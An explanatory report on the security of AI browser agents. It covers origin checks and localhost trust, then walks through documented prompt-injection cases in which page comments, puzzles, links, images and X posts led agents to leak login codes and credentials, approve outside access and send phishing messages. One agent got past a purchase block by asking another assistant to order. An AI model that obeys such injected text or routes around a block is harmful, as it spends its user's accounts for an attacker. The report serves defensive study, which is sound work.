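# Browser AI Agents and Malicious Web Pages: Origin Checks, Localhost Trust and Cross-Site Risks

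## How do browsers keep websites apart, and what is a browser agent?

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and can click, type or navigate for a user. An agentic browser is a browser with such an agent built in or added as an extension. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer such products. A user might ask the agent to summarise an article, find a hotel or fill in a form. The agent works through the pages step by step, often on sites where the user is logged in.

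Anyone can publish a web page, including attackers, so browser makers have spent decades limiting what a hostile page can do to the person who opens it. These limits apply to pages and the scripts (small programs) they carry. Browser makers did not design them for software that reads one page, keeps what it read, and then types into another page with the user's permissions.

### The sandbox and the same-origin policy

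Browsers contain web pages mainly through two barriers, according to *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026). The browser sandbox isolates web content from the rest of the computer, so a page's scripts cannot open the user's files or start other programs. The same-origin policy separates websites from one another. If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, a script on the attacker's page cannot read the account balance or alter the payment form.

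An origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port that identifies where a page comes from. The scheme is the first part of the address, usually http or its encrypted form, https. The host name, such as www.example.com, identifies the server. The port is a number that identifies one service among those running on the server. Most addresses omit the port, so the browser uses the default, which is 80 for http and 443 for https.

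*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four addresses with the starting page `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`, whose origin is (http, www.example.com, 80).

| Address | Its origin | Same origin as the starting page? |
|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | (http, www.example.com, 80) | Yes. Only the path differs, and the path does not count |
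| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | (https, www.example.com, 443) | No. The scheme differs, and the default port with it |
| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | (http, example.com, 80) | No. The host name lacks "www" |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | (http, www.example.com, 8080) | No. The port differs |

All three parts have to match exactly. The last three addresses also differ from one another, so the five pages belong to four origins, although a person glancing at them would probably take them for one website.

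*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard that defines origins, explains why the rule is so strict. If the scheme did not count, somebody tampering with an unencrypted connection could corrupt the http version of a site and use it to get at the https version. If only the last part of the host name counted, a university that let students publish pages at example.edu could expose the grades at grades.example.edu to those pages. Barth admits that origins are an imperfect unit. All the students' pages on example.edu share one origin, whether or not the students trust each other. Likewise, a stranger's comment on a forum is part of the forum's own origin.

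The policy restricts reading much more than sending. Barth explains that a script on one origin generally may not read information from another, but a page may display another origin's images, run a script fetched from it, or show one of its pages in a frame. A page may also send information to another origin, which browsers could hardly forbid, since following a link already sends a request to another site. The details vary between browser features, and W3C's *Same Origin Policy* states that there is no single policy. According to W3C, the variants share the aim of letting people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

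The policy does not restrict the user. A person who copies a number from one page and pastes it into another moves data across origins, but Wang and colleagues do not count this as a violation because the person did it knowingly. They do count automated transfers that the user has not authorised, which in an ordinary browser come from scripts. In 2011, nobody had to decide whether to treat an agent's copying like a script's or like a person's.

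An iframe is a page embedded inside another page, possibly from a different origin. Advertisements, maps and payment forms are often embedded this way. The result looks like one page, but if the origins differ, the browser prevents scripts in either page from reading the other. The two pages can still communicate through a messaging channel that browsers provide. A site can also block other sites from embedding its pages, and many sensitive sites do.

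### Cookies, forged requests and permitted reading

Web servers handle each request separately, so a site needs a way to recognise a user who has already logged in. It usually uses a cookie, a small piece of text that the server gives to the browser, which sends it back with later requests. After a login, the cookie stands in for the password until the session ends, so anyone who can send requests with that cookie attached can do what the user can do.

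Browsers traditionally attached cookies based on a request's destination, regardless of which page caused the request. Because pages can also send requests to other origins, this makes cross-site request forgery possible, an attack in which one site causes an unwanted action on another where the user is logged in. Suppose a shop's server changes the delivery address whenever it receives a certain request with a valid cookie. A hostile page can make the user's browser send that request, and the browser adds the cookie, so the server changes the address as if the customer had asked. The ban on reading replies from other origins does not prevent this, because the hostile page does not need to read the shop's reply. The attack works because the server accepts a valid cookie as proof that the user meant to send the request, when the cookie shows only whose browser sent it.

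Servers can defend themselves by putting a secret value in their own forms and refusing requests that lack it, by checking which site caused a request, or by marking a cookie so that the browser withholds it from most requests that start on other sites. The cookie defence works by site, which is a broader category than origin. Two addresses are "same-site" if they share a scheme and a registered domain such as example.com, even if their subdomains or ports differ, according to web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"*. So login.example.com and www.example.com are different origins on the same site, and a defence that stops requests between sites does not block requests between those two.

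A site may want other origins to read its data, as when a weather service supplies forecasts to many pages. Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) is the standard way to allow this. The browser includes the requesting page's origin in the request, and the server's reply carries a header (a labelled line that accompanies the content) listing which origins may read it. The server can name particular origins. It can also use a wildcard that admits every site, as GRNET-CERT, the security team of the Greek research network, notes. If the header doesn't allow the page's origin, the browser prevents the page's script from reading the reply.

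Under CORS, the browser sends the plain kinds of request that web forms have always been able to send, then checks the reply. By then, the server may already have acted. The browser asks permission in advance only for less ordinary requests, so CORS is not a general barrier against requests, though it is easy to mistake for one.

### Localhost, WebSockets and the Origin header

Localhost, also called loopback, is the address a computer uses to reach services running on itself. Traffic to it never leaves the machine. Programmers use it to test a website before publishing it, and desktop programs use it to pass messages between their parts. Each service listens on its own port, so browsers treat two services on one computer as different origins.

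Developers often treat a localhost service as private, and some don't require a password because only programs on the same computer can connect. But the browser is one of those programs, and it runs scripts from all over the web. When one of these scripts causes a request to localhost, the connection starts on the user's own machine, so checking only the sender's network address won't reveal that a website triggered it.

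Many of these services use WebSockets, which are lasting two-way connections between a page or program and a server. Ordinary web traffic consists of a request and then a reply, which suits documents but is clumsy for chat or live prices. A WebSocket starts with one request and response, called the handshake, after which either side can send messages at any time. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011) leaves it to the server to decide which sites' pages may connect, so the server needs to know where the page came from.

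The Origin header is a line in a request in which the browser names the origin of the page making the request. An origin check is a server's test of that header. Fette and Melnikov recommend that any server meant only for certain sites compare the header with the origins it expects and refuse the handshake if there is no match. The header also helps against request forgery, and Mozilla describes it as context that lets servers make educated decisions about requests that would change something.

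Several of the failures reported in 2025 and 2026 depend on what the Origin header contains. The header names the page's origin, not the computer's location. Suppose a user opens a page at `https://news.example` while a service runs on port 9000 of the same computer. If a script on the page contacts the service, the request comes from the user's own machine, but its Origin header reads `https://news.example`, so a service that checks the header can reject it. If the browser loaded the page from localhost instead, the page's requests carry a localhost origin. "Localhost" here means whichever computer the browser is running on, which might be the user's laptop or a rented server on another continent.

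Browsers also leave the Origin header out of some requests. According to http.dev, an unofficial reference, these include same-origin requests that only fetch a page or file, so a missing header proves little. Barth's standard requires browsers to send "null" instead of an origin in contexts they treat as privacy-sensitive.

The larger limitation is that only browsers can be relied on to fill in the header correctly. The protection depends on scripts inside a page being unable to change what the browser writes there, but a program that is not a browser writes its own headers and can put in any origin. Fette and Melnikov warn server developers about this, and add that the header was never meant to keep other programs from connecting. An origin check can therefore stop a hostile page in a browser that sets the header correctly, but it cannot establish who is on the other end of a connection.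 A server that has to establish this must require a password, a secret token or some other proof of identity.

### Four designs of browser agent

All browser agents that can act follow the same loop, which Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mind the Web*. The software gathers content from the current page, sends it to a language model with the user's task, receives an instruction such as clicking a button, carries it out, and repeats the process with whatever the page shows next. Some agents read the page's underlying structure, which may include text that the user cannot see. Others work from screenshots, which capture pictures and the contents of frames. Many combine the two. The agent also keeps a record of the task so far, so data from one page can still be in the model's input after the agent moves to another site.

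Browser agents differ in how much of the browser they can reach and whose logins they use. Most follow one of four designs, though some mix features.

The most restricted kind of browser agent is a sidebar that receives page text. Among the seven agentic browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested in January and February 2026, Firefox AI Mode was the clearest example. When the user presses a button, Firefox sends the chosen model a message containing the page's text, without any embedded frames. The user can read that message in the chat window. The model cannot click or type. Brave's Leo and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge did not type into pages either, although Copilot could read several open tabs without asking first. A sidebar has no logins of its own, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that every product they tested receives pages as the user sees them. If the user asks for a summary of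 an open inbox, the sidebar therefore receives private mail.

A built-in agent that can act has far more reach. Gemini in Chrome by itself answers questions about a page, while its "auto browse" feature carries out tasks of several steps. *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026) reports that auto browse asks for confirmation before certain sensitive actions. Perplexity's Comet browser also has an agent that can act. These agents normally work inside the user's own sessions, so a site cannot easily tell the agent's clicks from the user's. Some products require the user to allow this first. In ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, agent mode used the user's logins only after the user had turned on a "logged in" setting, which then stayed on.

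An agent can also run in an extension, an add-on that the user installs in an existing browser. One example is Anthropic's extension, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner call Claude for Chrome and Anthropic calls Claude in Chrome in its safety guide. An extension's powers depend on the permissions the user grants at installation, and agents request broad ones. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI's extension may ask to read and change all data on all websites, manage downloads, and communicate with cooperating programs on the computer. It works in the user's regular Chrome profile, with the accounts already signed in there. In the University of Washington tests, Anthropic's extension could run its own scripts inside pages and read a password that the screen showed only as dots.

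OpenAI adds its own control on top of Chrome's permissions. By default, the agent asks before it uses each new website. It identifies the website by host, which is only one of the three parts of an origin.

In the fourth design, a software framework starts and controls a browser, often a headless one, which runs without a visible window. Programmers have used headless browsers for years to test websites with scripts that fix every step in advance, whereas an agent framework has a language model choose the steps. Like a visible browser, a headless one runs the scripts on the pages it opens, stores cookies, and fills in the Origin header with the page's origin.

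Which logins such an agent has depends on where the browser runs and how it starts. Shapira and colleagues distinguish a fresh browser on the user's machine from a browser on a remote one. The fresh local browser starts without the user's cookies or saved passwords, though the user can log in during the task or supply credentials. The agent can still reach the files on the computer. The remote browser has neither the files nor the existing logins, but some services let a user log in there and keep the login for later sessions. In a local browser, headless or not, "localhost" means the user's computer with all the services running on it, while in a remote browser it means the provider's machine.

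A fresh browser is therefore safer for the user's accounts than an extension in a signed-in profile, at least until somebody logs in, but it is not necessarily safer for the user's computer.

### Products and their names in December 2026

Much of the published research concerns ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that OpenAI released in October 2025 and has since retired. In July 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that Atlas would close on August 9. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app or, for help inside Chrome, to an extension or sidebar.

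The ChatGPT desktop app now includes several of these designs. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* lists the app's plugins as Browser, a browser built into the app; Chrome, which connects to the user's regular browser through the extension; and Computer Use, which operates other desktop programs. The built-in browser keeps its cookies and logins separate from the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. A cloud browser runs remotely and can continue a task in the background. Someone who says "ChatGPT was using my browser" may mean any of these, and each gives ChatGPT access to different accounts.

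Google kept its product names as it expanded access to auto browse, which launched in January 2026 for subscribers to the more expensive AI Pro and Ultra plans. On December 4, McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that the feature was being extended to AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

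A hostile page can misdirect an agent through prompt injection, which is text in content the agent reads that it wrongly treats as an instruction. The text might be in an article, a product review or an advertisement. This problem is new for browsers. Under Barth's standard, a script carries the full authority of its origin, while an image is passive and carries none. The words in a comment have no power over an ordinary browser either. But a language model receives the comment and the user's request as the same kind of input, and may act on the comment.

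A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate privileges for someone who lacks them. In cross-site request forgery, for example, a hostile page that doesn't have the customer's cookie causes the browser to send a request with it. A browser agent can also be a confused deputy, with wider privileges than a cookie gives on one site. Depending on its design, it may be able to read every page the user can open, press buttons on those pages, and reach programs or files on the computer.

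## Why can a web page steer an agent into using its owner's privileges?

The attack usually starts with a harmless request from the user, such as asking for a summary of a discussion thread. The model receives the page along with the request, so anyone who wrote part of the page can put instructions in the model's input.

The model can't reliably tell the user's request from the page's text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model does not process data and instructions differently. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can label the page's text as untrusted, which helps, but the label is just more text for the model to interpret. Willison (2025) adds in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful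 because they follow instructions in ordinary language, and that they often follow them no matter who wrote them. Models also don't behave the same way every time, so a page that fails to mislead an agent in one test may succeed in the next.

If the model takes text that a stranger put on a web page as part of its task, its next output looks like any other command to open a page, fill in a box or press a button. The agent software carries out the command in the user's logged-in browser, so the website treats the request as the user's own.

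Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested this chain with an open-source agent framework and models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a status page, but a note on the page, worded like a routine workflow instruction, led the agent to approve a third party's access to the user's account. In another, the user asked the agent to finish some setup work, and a note led it to register an outside address to receive the account's billing events. The unauthorised action went through in all 73 runs with these notes and in none of the 92 runs with the same tasks and a harmless note. Most of those 92 runs also lacked the link to the approval page, but 20 kept a link to the settings page and the agents still registered nothing, so the injected words made the difference. A real service might have stopped the action by asking for a password or a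 second confirmation, which Hossen's test server did not do.

Hossen traces the problem to the original example of a confused deputy, a compiler (a program that translates source code) with permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it because nothing checked whether the user was allowed to change it. With a browser agent, the page chooses the target and the agent acts on it with the permissions of the user's session. Putting a secret value in a website's form stops many forged requests but not this attack, because the agent opens the genuine form and submits it with the secret value included.

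### Brave's report on Comet

Brave, a browser maker with its own AI assistant, found this weakness in Perplexity's Comet in July 2025. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, reported in August that when a user asked Comet to summarise a page, it passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing that text from the user's request. The design depended on the model treating the text only as material to summarise.

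In Brave's demonstration, the page was a Reddit thread with instructions hidden in a comment. When the user clicked the summary button, the assistant collected the email address of the user's Perplexity account and a one-time login code from the user's Gmail, then posted both in a reply to the comment. With these, the attacker could take over the account. The user did nothing after the first click, and the attacker only had to post a comment, not control Reddit.

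The same-origin policy did not prevent this because no script on Reddit tried to read the mailbox. The assistant opened the mailbox as the user could have, and the code entered the model's input. Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers keep the user's request separate from page content, check each proposed action against that request, and ask the user before sensitive steps. They also questioned whether an assistant summarising Reddit needs to be able to open email.

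Brave reported the flaw on July 25. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the following day. By August 13 the flaw appeared to be closed, and Brave published its account on August 20. Brave later added that further testing showed Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack. Perplexity disagreed. "This vulnerability is fixed," its head of communications said, according to the trade publication PPC Land, adding that the company had worked directly with Brave on the repair.

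Both statements could be true if Perplexity had blocked the demonstrated attack while variants still worked. Neither company published enough detail to show whether this happened. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) described another way to attack Comet.

Perplexity knew about this type of attack before it launched Comet. An April 2025 audit it commissioned from the security firm Trail of Bits showed that a page could make the assistant send the user's Gmail messages to an outside server when the user asked for a summary. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) quotes Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, as saying that the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch." Three months after the audit, Brave also got data out of a Gmail account through a request for a summary. Perplexity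 may well have closed every route the auditors showed it, but the model could still mistake a page's text for instructions.

### What has to be present for serious harm

A misled agent can do serious damage only if it can reach something valuable and act on it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a way around access controls. It argues that developers should try to block hostile text and also ask what authority untrusted content can cause an agent to exercise.

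Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. In Brave's demonstration, these were the mailbox, the Reddit comment and the public reply.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this list to include access to sensitive systems and the ability to change state, for example by altering an account setting. Hossen's experiment shows why that matters for browser agents. The agent caused harm by approving lasting access for a third party, even though it did not send any private data itself. Meta advises that an agent have no more than two of the three properties in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it.

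If the agent reads no untrusted content, the attacker's instruction never reaches the model. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that processes only messages from trusted senders. Untrusted content is harder for a browser agent to avoid, because legitimate sites also contain text from third parties. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a shopping page that mixes the shop's own text with customer reviews and advertisements. Restricting the agent to approved shops would not keep out a malicious review.

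An agent without access to anything valuable may still obey an attacker, but it can give away much less. Meta suggests running a web research assistant in a restricted browser without the user's existing logins. Such an agent might visit the wrong sites or return a false answer, but it couldn't open the user's mail. It also couldn't pay a bill or manage a calendar, which are the sort of tasks people want browser agents to do.

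The third option is to let the agent read both private data and hostile text but prevent it from acting on them unsupervised. Meta's email assistant could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person had checked the draft. Willison found that vendors usually fixed reported flaws by closing the route through which data left. But there are many such routes, and even loading an image can pass information to another server. Meta acknowledges that human approval is imperfect too, because people sometimes confirm warnings without reading them.

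An agent's powers can also change during a session. Meta says an agent could start on the open web without access to private systems, then gain that access after permanently losing its ability to communicate externally. David C recommends a stricter rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. He credits the rule to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, Comet could not have opened the user's mailbox while processing the comment, because the commenter had no right to open it.

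### Trail of Bits' threat model

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* set out a more detailed account of how data moves through these products. It divides the system into four trust zones, which should exchange data only under control:

- The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state on the user's side.
- Third-party servers run the language model when an outside company provides it.
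- Browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each of which is a separate zone.
- The external network is the wider internet, including attackers' pages and documents.

Each tool the agent uses moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four classes of violation.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted material enters the chat context | A document causes the agent to give a false answer |
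| CTX_IN ("context in") | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The agent reads a page on which the user is logged in |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Data from the chat context changes the user's state on a website or in the browser | The agent logs the user into an attacker's account |
| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Data from the chat context leaves in an outside request | The agent sends part of the conversation to an attacker |

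Injection alone can mislead the user. In one test, it led the agent to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. If the agent can also make outside requests, the attacker can obtain the conversation. If the agent can read logged-in pages as well, the attacker can also obtain private data from those pages. Injection, outside requests and access to logged-in pages together match Willison's three conditions.

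The login attack in the table does not fit Willison's list, which he wrote to explain data theft by the agent itself. The agent reads no private data and sends none to the attacker, but the user is now in the attacker's account without knowing it and may enter private information there later. Meta comes closer to covering this attack because it includes changes of state.

Trail of Bits compares these attacks with two older web flaws, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a malicious script to run as part of a trusted website. The false answers resemble the "reflected" form, in which a visitor typically triggers the script by opening a malicious link. In another test, an Instagram direct message caused the agent to leak the user's contacts or messages when the user asked for a summary. That resembles the "persistent" form, in which the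 website stores the attacker's material and shows it to visitors. Trail of Bits likens the theft of data from a second website to cross-site request forgery because the agent's requests automatically carry the user's cookies.

The agent attack goes further than an ordinary forged request, however, because the agent can also read the reply and pass its contents on.

The affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a company agree on when to publish so that the company can fix a flaw first. Trail of Bits therefore did not name the products, saying the design flaws affect agentic browsers broadly. Its account does not show which browsers failed which tests or whether the vendors have since fixed the flaws. As an immediate remedy, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that cannot use the user's cookies or history.

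### Why script defences do not stop injected language

Websites have several defences against malicious scripts. They can sanitise what users submit, removing or neutralising anything a browser would run as code. They can put advertisements in restricted iframes. They can send the browser a content security policy, which limits the scripts a page may run and the sources it may load material from. All of these defences depend on the browser's ability to tell code from text.

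An injected instruction can be an ordinary sentence. A sanitiser finds no code in it and leaves it in the review, as it would a complaint about late delivery. A content security policy's limits on scripts don't apply either, because the browser displays the sentence without executing it. The sentence has an effect only when the language model reads it, and the policy does not govern how the model interprets words. Similarly, a restricted iframe keeps an advertisement's scripts away from the surrounding page, but the agent may still read the advertisement's text.

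Villa and Tan call this kind of attack cross-site prompting and stress that it can occur on honest sites that follow good practice against malicious scripts. They add that a filter on the agent's actions is hard to build because the same type of click might buy a product, answer an attacker's review or open an advertisement, depending on where the button is. A defence has to examine the page to judge the click, and the attacker may have written part of that page.

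David C makes a related argument about SQL injection, in which text entered on a website runs as a command in its database. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the entered text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Current language models have no equivalent way to separate commands from other text. David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, because the comparison encourages developers to expect a complete fix that may never exist.

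Trail of Bits draws on the history of web security more readily than David C does, but their recommendations largely agree, and neither relies on removing every malicious sentence. Trail of Bits concludes from that history that data from different sources should be isolated, and David C wants conventional software to limit what the model can do.

### Would a deceived person pose the same risk?

A human assistant with the user's passwords could also fall for a fraudulent page. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, which means manipulating someone into helping an attacker. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and regularly hears false stories. OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks on agents increasingly resemble such stories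 rather than crude commands. It has also said that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025).

The technology site The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and misplaced trust, while the agent's weakness is technical. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) draws the same distinction. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe defences that people have and models lack. A restaurant worker, for example, considers who is asking and what the job allows, pauses when a request seems odd, and can consult a manager. The essay concedes that these defences sometimes fail. A caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees.

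The Comet audit suggests that models can also fail in ways people would not. One of Trail of Bits' test pages contained accidental spelling mistakes, and the assistant obeyed the page's message. After the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent. Most people would probably find the misspelled version more suspicious.

Two studies compared how people and agents respond to dark patterns, which are page designs that push visitors into choices they did not intend. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), 200 people completed 1,600 tasks. The designs worked on them in 31.0% of the artificial tasks and 33.4% of the tasks from real websites, compared with more than 70% for the agents. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided 67.5% of the deceptive designs, and five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. People succumbed about a third of the time in both studies, but agents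 did much worse than people only in *DECEPTICON*.

Neither result settles the question for prompt injection, because a dark pattern usually steers a choice within the task, such as which option to accept, while an injected instruction can send the agent to an unrelated account. The agents in both studies also used models from 2025 or earlier.

The comparison with people is most convincing for well-disguised attacks. An office worker might have obeyed the note in Hossen's experiment, and criminals already trick people into approving access on genuine consent screens. The comparison is much less convincing for Brave's demonstration, because a person asked to summarise a Reddit thread would be very unlikely to fetch a login code from their employer's mailbox and post it publicly because of instructions in a comment.

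Even where the comparison holds, it is a reason to restrict agents. Companies know that customers will deceive some of their staff, so they limit the refunds any one worker can give. OpenAI recommends similar limits for agents.

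## Through what content have researchers misled browser agents?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers misled browser agents with text in web pages and images, links and addresses, emails and calendar invitations, and material the product had stored for later use. These channels get past different precautions. For example, a browser maker that distrusts web pages may still treat the contents of a link as the user's own words.

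The demonstrations also vary in how much they prove. In a full demonstration, the planted content led the agent to take private data or do something harmful in a test account. In a partial one, the agent obeyed a harmless instruction, and the researchers inferred that it would obey a harmful one.

Many of these findings come from companies with a commercial interest in them. LayerX, Zenity, NeuralTrust and Cato Networks sell security products to companies, and Brave makes a rival browser. Zenity (2026) announced $125 million in new funding in the same week as its largest set of browser findings. Techstrong TV's *Inside BioShocking* presented LayerX's research in an interview with LayerX's head of product marketing, weeks after the internet company Akamai had bought LayerX. The findings may still be right, and vendors confirmed several of them by issuing fixes. But the researchers sometimes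 claim more in their summaries than their tests showed.

### Text on web pages

Brave used page text in its first attack on Comet. Trail of Bits had already used it in an audit it carried out in April 2025 and published in February 2026. Both were full demonstrations in which private data left the user's Gmail account. The audit is unusual evidence because Perplexity, whose product failed, commissioned it.

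The first tests of ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, mostly demonstrated only partial attacks. Futurism reported that a researcher got Atlas to print "Trust No AI" instead of summarising a Google Docs document. Atlas had clearly followed the document's text, but nothing private leaked. Fortune described another test, in which a button on a web page secretly changed the clipboard, which could harm a user who later pasted a hostile address without looking at it.

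The security firm SPLX showed that a site could recognise an AI visitor and give it a different page from the one a person would see, according to Particle.news' *Security Researchers Uncover Critical Flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. A user who opened the page to check the agent's work might find nothing wrong. SPLX told CyberScoop that OpenAI had not answered its earlier attempts to contact the company about similar research.

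OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, responded to the early reports by describing systems for detecting and quickly blocking attack campaigns. He also pointed to a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user attentive on sensitive sites. Both modes limit the damage after the model has followed a page's instructions, and both depend on the user to some extent.

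### BioShocking: a theft presented as a game

In its BioShocking research, published in June 2026, LayerX tested page text on six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Chrome extension, and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. The name comes from the video game *BioShock*, whose main character believes in a false reality and obeys anyone who uses a certain phrase.

The test page contained a puzzle, and the user asked the agent to solve it. The puzzle rejected correct arithmetic and rewarded wrong answers, so the agent could progress only by accepting the puzzle's rules. The final move was to collect and hand over login credentials from a GitHub repository (an online store for a software project's code) that the user's browser could already open. All six agents completed the move, and none objected that it was giving away credentials.

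Model developers train their models to refuse actions such as leaking a password. LayerX argues that this training failed because a refusal depends on how the model interprets its situation, which the attacker's page had described. The explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it. LayerX reports no comparison in which a page asked for the same credentials without a game, so some of the agents might have handed them over anyway. Hossen's experiment with account approvals did include such a comparison. LayerX also doesn't give the number of attempts per product.

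The report also says that an attacker could make an agent change passwords or install malware, but the researchers demonstrated only the theft of credentials from a plain text file, in what LayerX calls a controlled test environment. They did complete that theft from a logged-in account.

BioShocking shows a weakness in Brave's recommendation that the browser check each proposed action against the user's request. Such a check could have stopped Comet from opening a mailbox to summarise a Reddit thread. But when the user's request is to win a game, what winning involves depends on the page, and fetching some text looks like part of the task. LayerX recommends a confirmation that doesn't depend on judging the user's intent. The browser would ask before the agent read from any logged-in repository, mailbox or password manager, whatever the agent's reason. LayerX also recommends that agents raise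 an alarm when they read on a page that normal rules no longer apply, and that users be able to restrict a session to the sites a task needs.

LayerX reported the problem to the six vendors between October 20, 2025 and January 26, 2026. It assigned the status labels itself, listing OpenAI's product as fixed and Perplexity's case as "Closed / ignored". It says the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. It lists Anthropic's case as "Patch failed", which suggests that Anthropic tried a fix and the attack still worked.

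### PleaseFix and a comment on X

PleaseFix is a family of attacks that differ in how the hostile content reaches the browser agent. Zenity (2026) announced it on March 3 with attacks on Comet. In August, at the Black Hat security conference, Zenity added attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The name adapts ClickFix, a fraud in which a fake error message persuades a person to run a harmful command.

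Zenity calls the shared mechanism "intent collision". The agent combines the attacker's instructions with the user's task into a single plan, then carries it out as if the user had asked for all of it. In the email, calendar and X cases, the user first had to give the agent an ordinary task, although Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes the attacks as needing "zero human intervention". The victim didn't have to click on anything suspicious or approve the theft.

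The attack on Atlas used a comment on the social network X. In the version that SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post, but a comment under the post sent the agent to a malicious page. The agent then opened WhatsApp in the browser, read the victim's contact list and sent phishing messages to everyone on it. As with Brave's Reddit comment, the attacker only needed to be able to post on a legitimate site.

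In a second demonstration, Atlas put goods in the victim's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had prevented the agent from pressing the final purchase button, but the agent got round this by asking Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. The restriction relied on the button being the only way to buy, and Amazon had since added another. A check on the order itself, such as Amazon asking the account holder to confirm a new address, would cover both routes, provided the agent could not give the confirmation.

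Zenity reported these attacks to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report, but SecurityWeek described the attacks as still unpatched in August, when OpenAI retired Atlas. OpenAI had told users to move off Atlas because a discontinued browser may stop receiving security updates. The retirement does not establish whether Atlas's successors would follow the same comment.

### Text in images

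An agent that reads screenshots can pick up text that a person would overlook. Brave's October 2025 research used text that was almost invisible against the image behind it. When the user took a screenshot and asked Comet about it, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model with the question. Comet treated everything in the screenshot as if the user had chosen to submit it, including text the user couldn't see.

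The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik steered Comet with text in image descriptions and with invisible and low-contrast text on the page. Comet displayed a message he had written and then continued with a normal-looking summary, which made the manipulation harder to notice. The test changed only Comet's answer, and no data left the browser, but a false warning from a trusted assistant could lead a user to a fraudulent site. Olejnik adds that the same method works in shared documents, so a trusted colleague could unknowingly pass on the hostile text.

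Removing invisible text from the page before the model reads it would help with Olejnik's cases, but it would miss words that are part of an image. The product therefore has to treat anything it reads in an image as untrusted, even when the user supplied the image.

### Links and addresses

A web address can include text such as a search term, and some agentic browsers pass this text to the model. If the browser treats the text as typed by the user, an instruction in a link bypasses any checks the browser applies to pages.

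In October 2025, LayerX's *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* demonstrated CometJacking, an attack that gave Perplexity's Comet browser instructions through a prepared link. One click could expose data that Comet had handled earlier, such as an email the user had asked it to rewrite. The page behind the link did not have to contain anything hostile. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, also said that criminals could put the instructions in a web page or a comment, though Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025) presents this as a possibility "in theory".

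LayerX told Perplexity about the weakness in late August, according to *CommetJacking attack tricks Comet browser into stealing emails*. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn of "CometJacking" Vulnerability in Perplexity's AI Browser* notes that Perplexity said it posed no security risk. That is hard to reconcile with a demonstration that reached connected email and calendar services. Olejnik also described a crafted link containing an instruction that Comet obeyed as if the user had typed it. Comet could have avoided the problem by showing the text from the link and waiting for the user to submit it.

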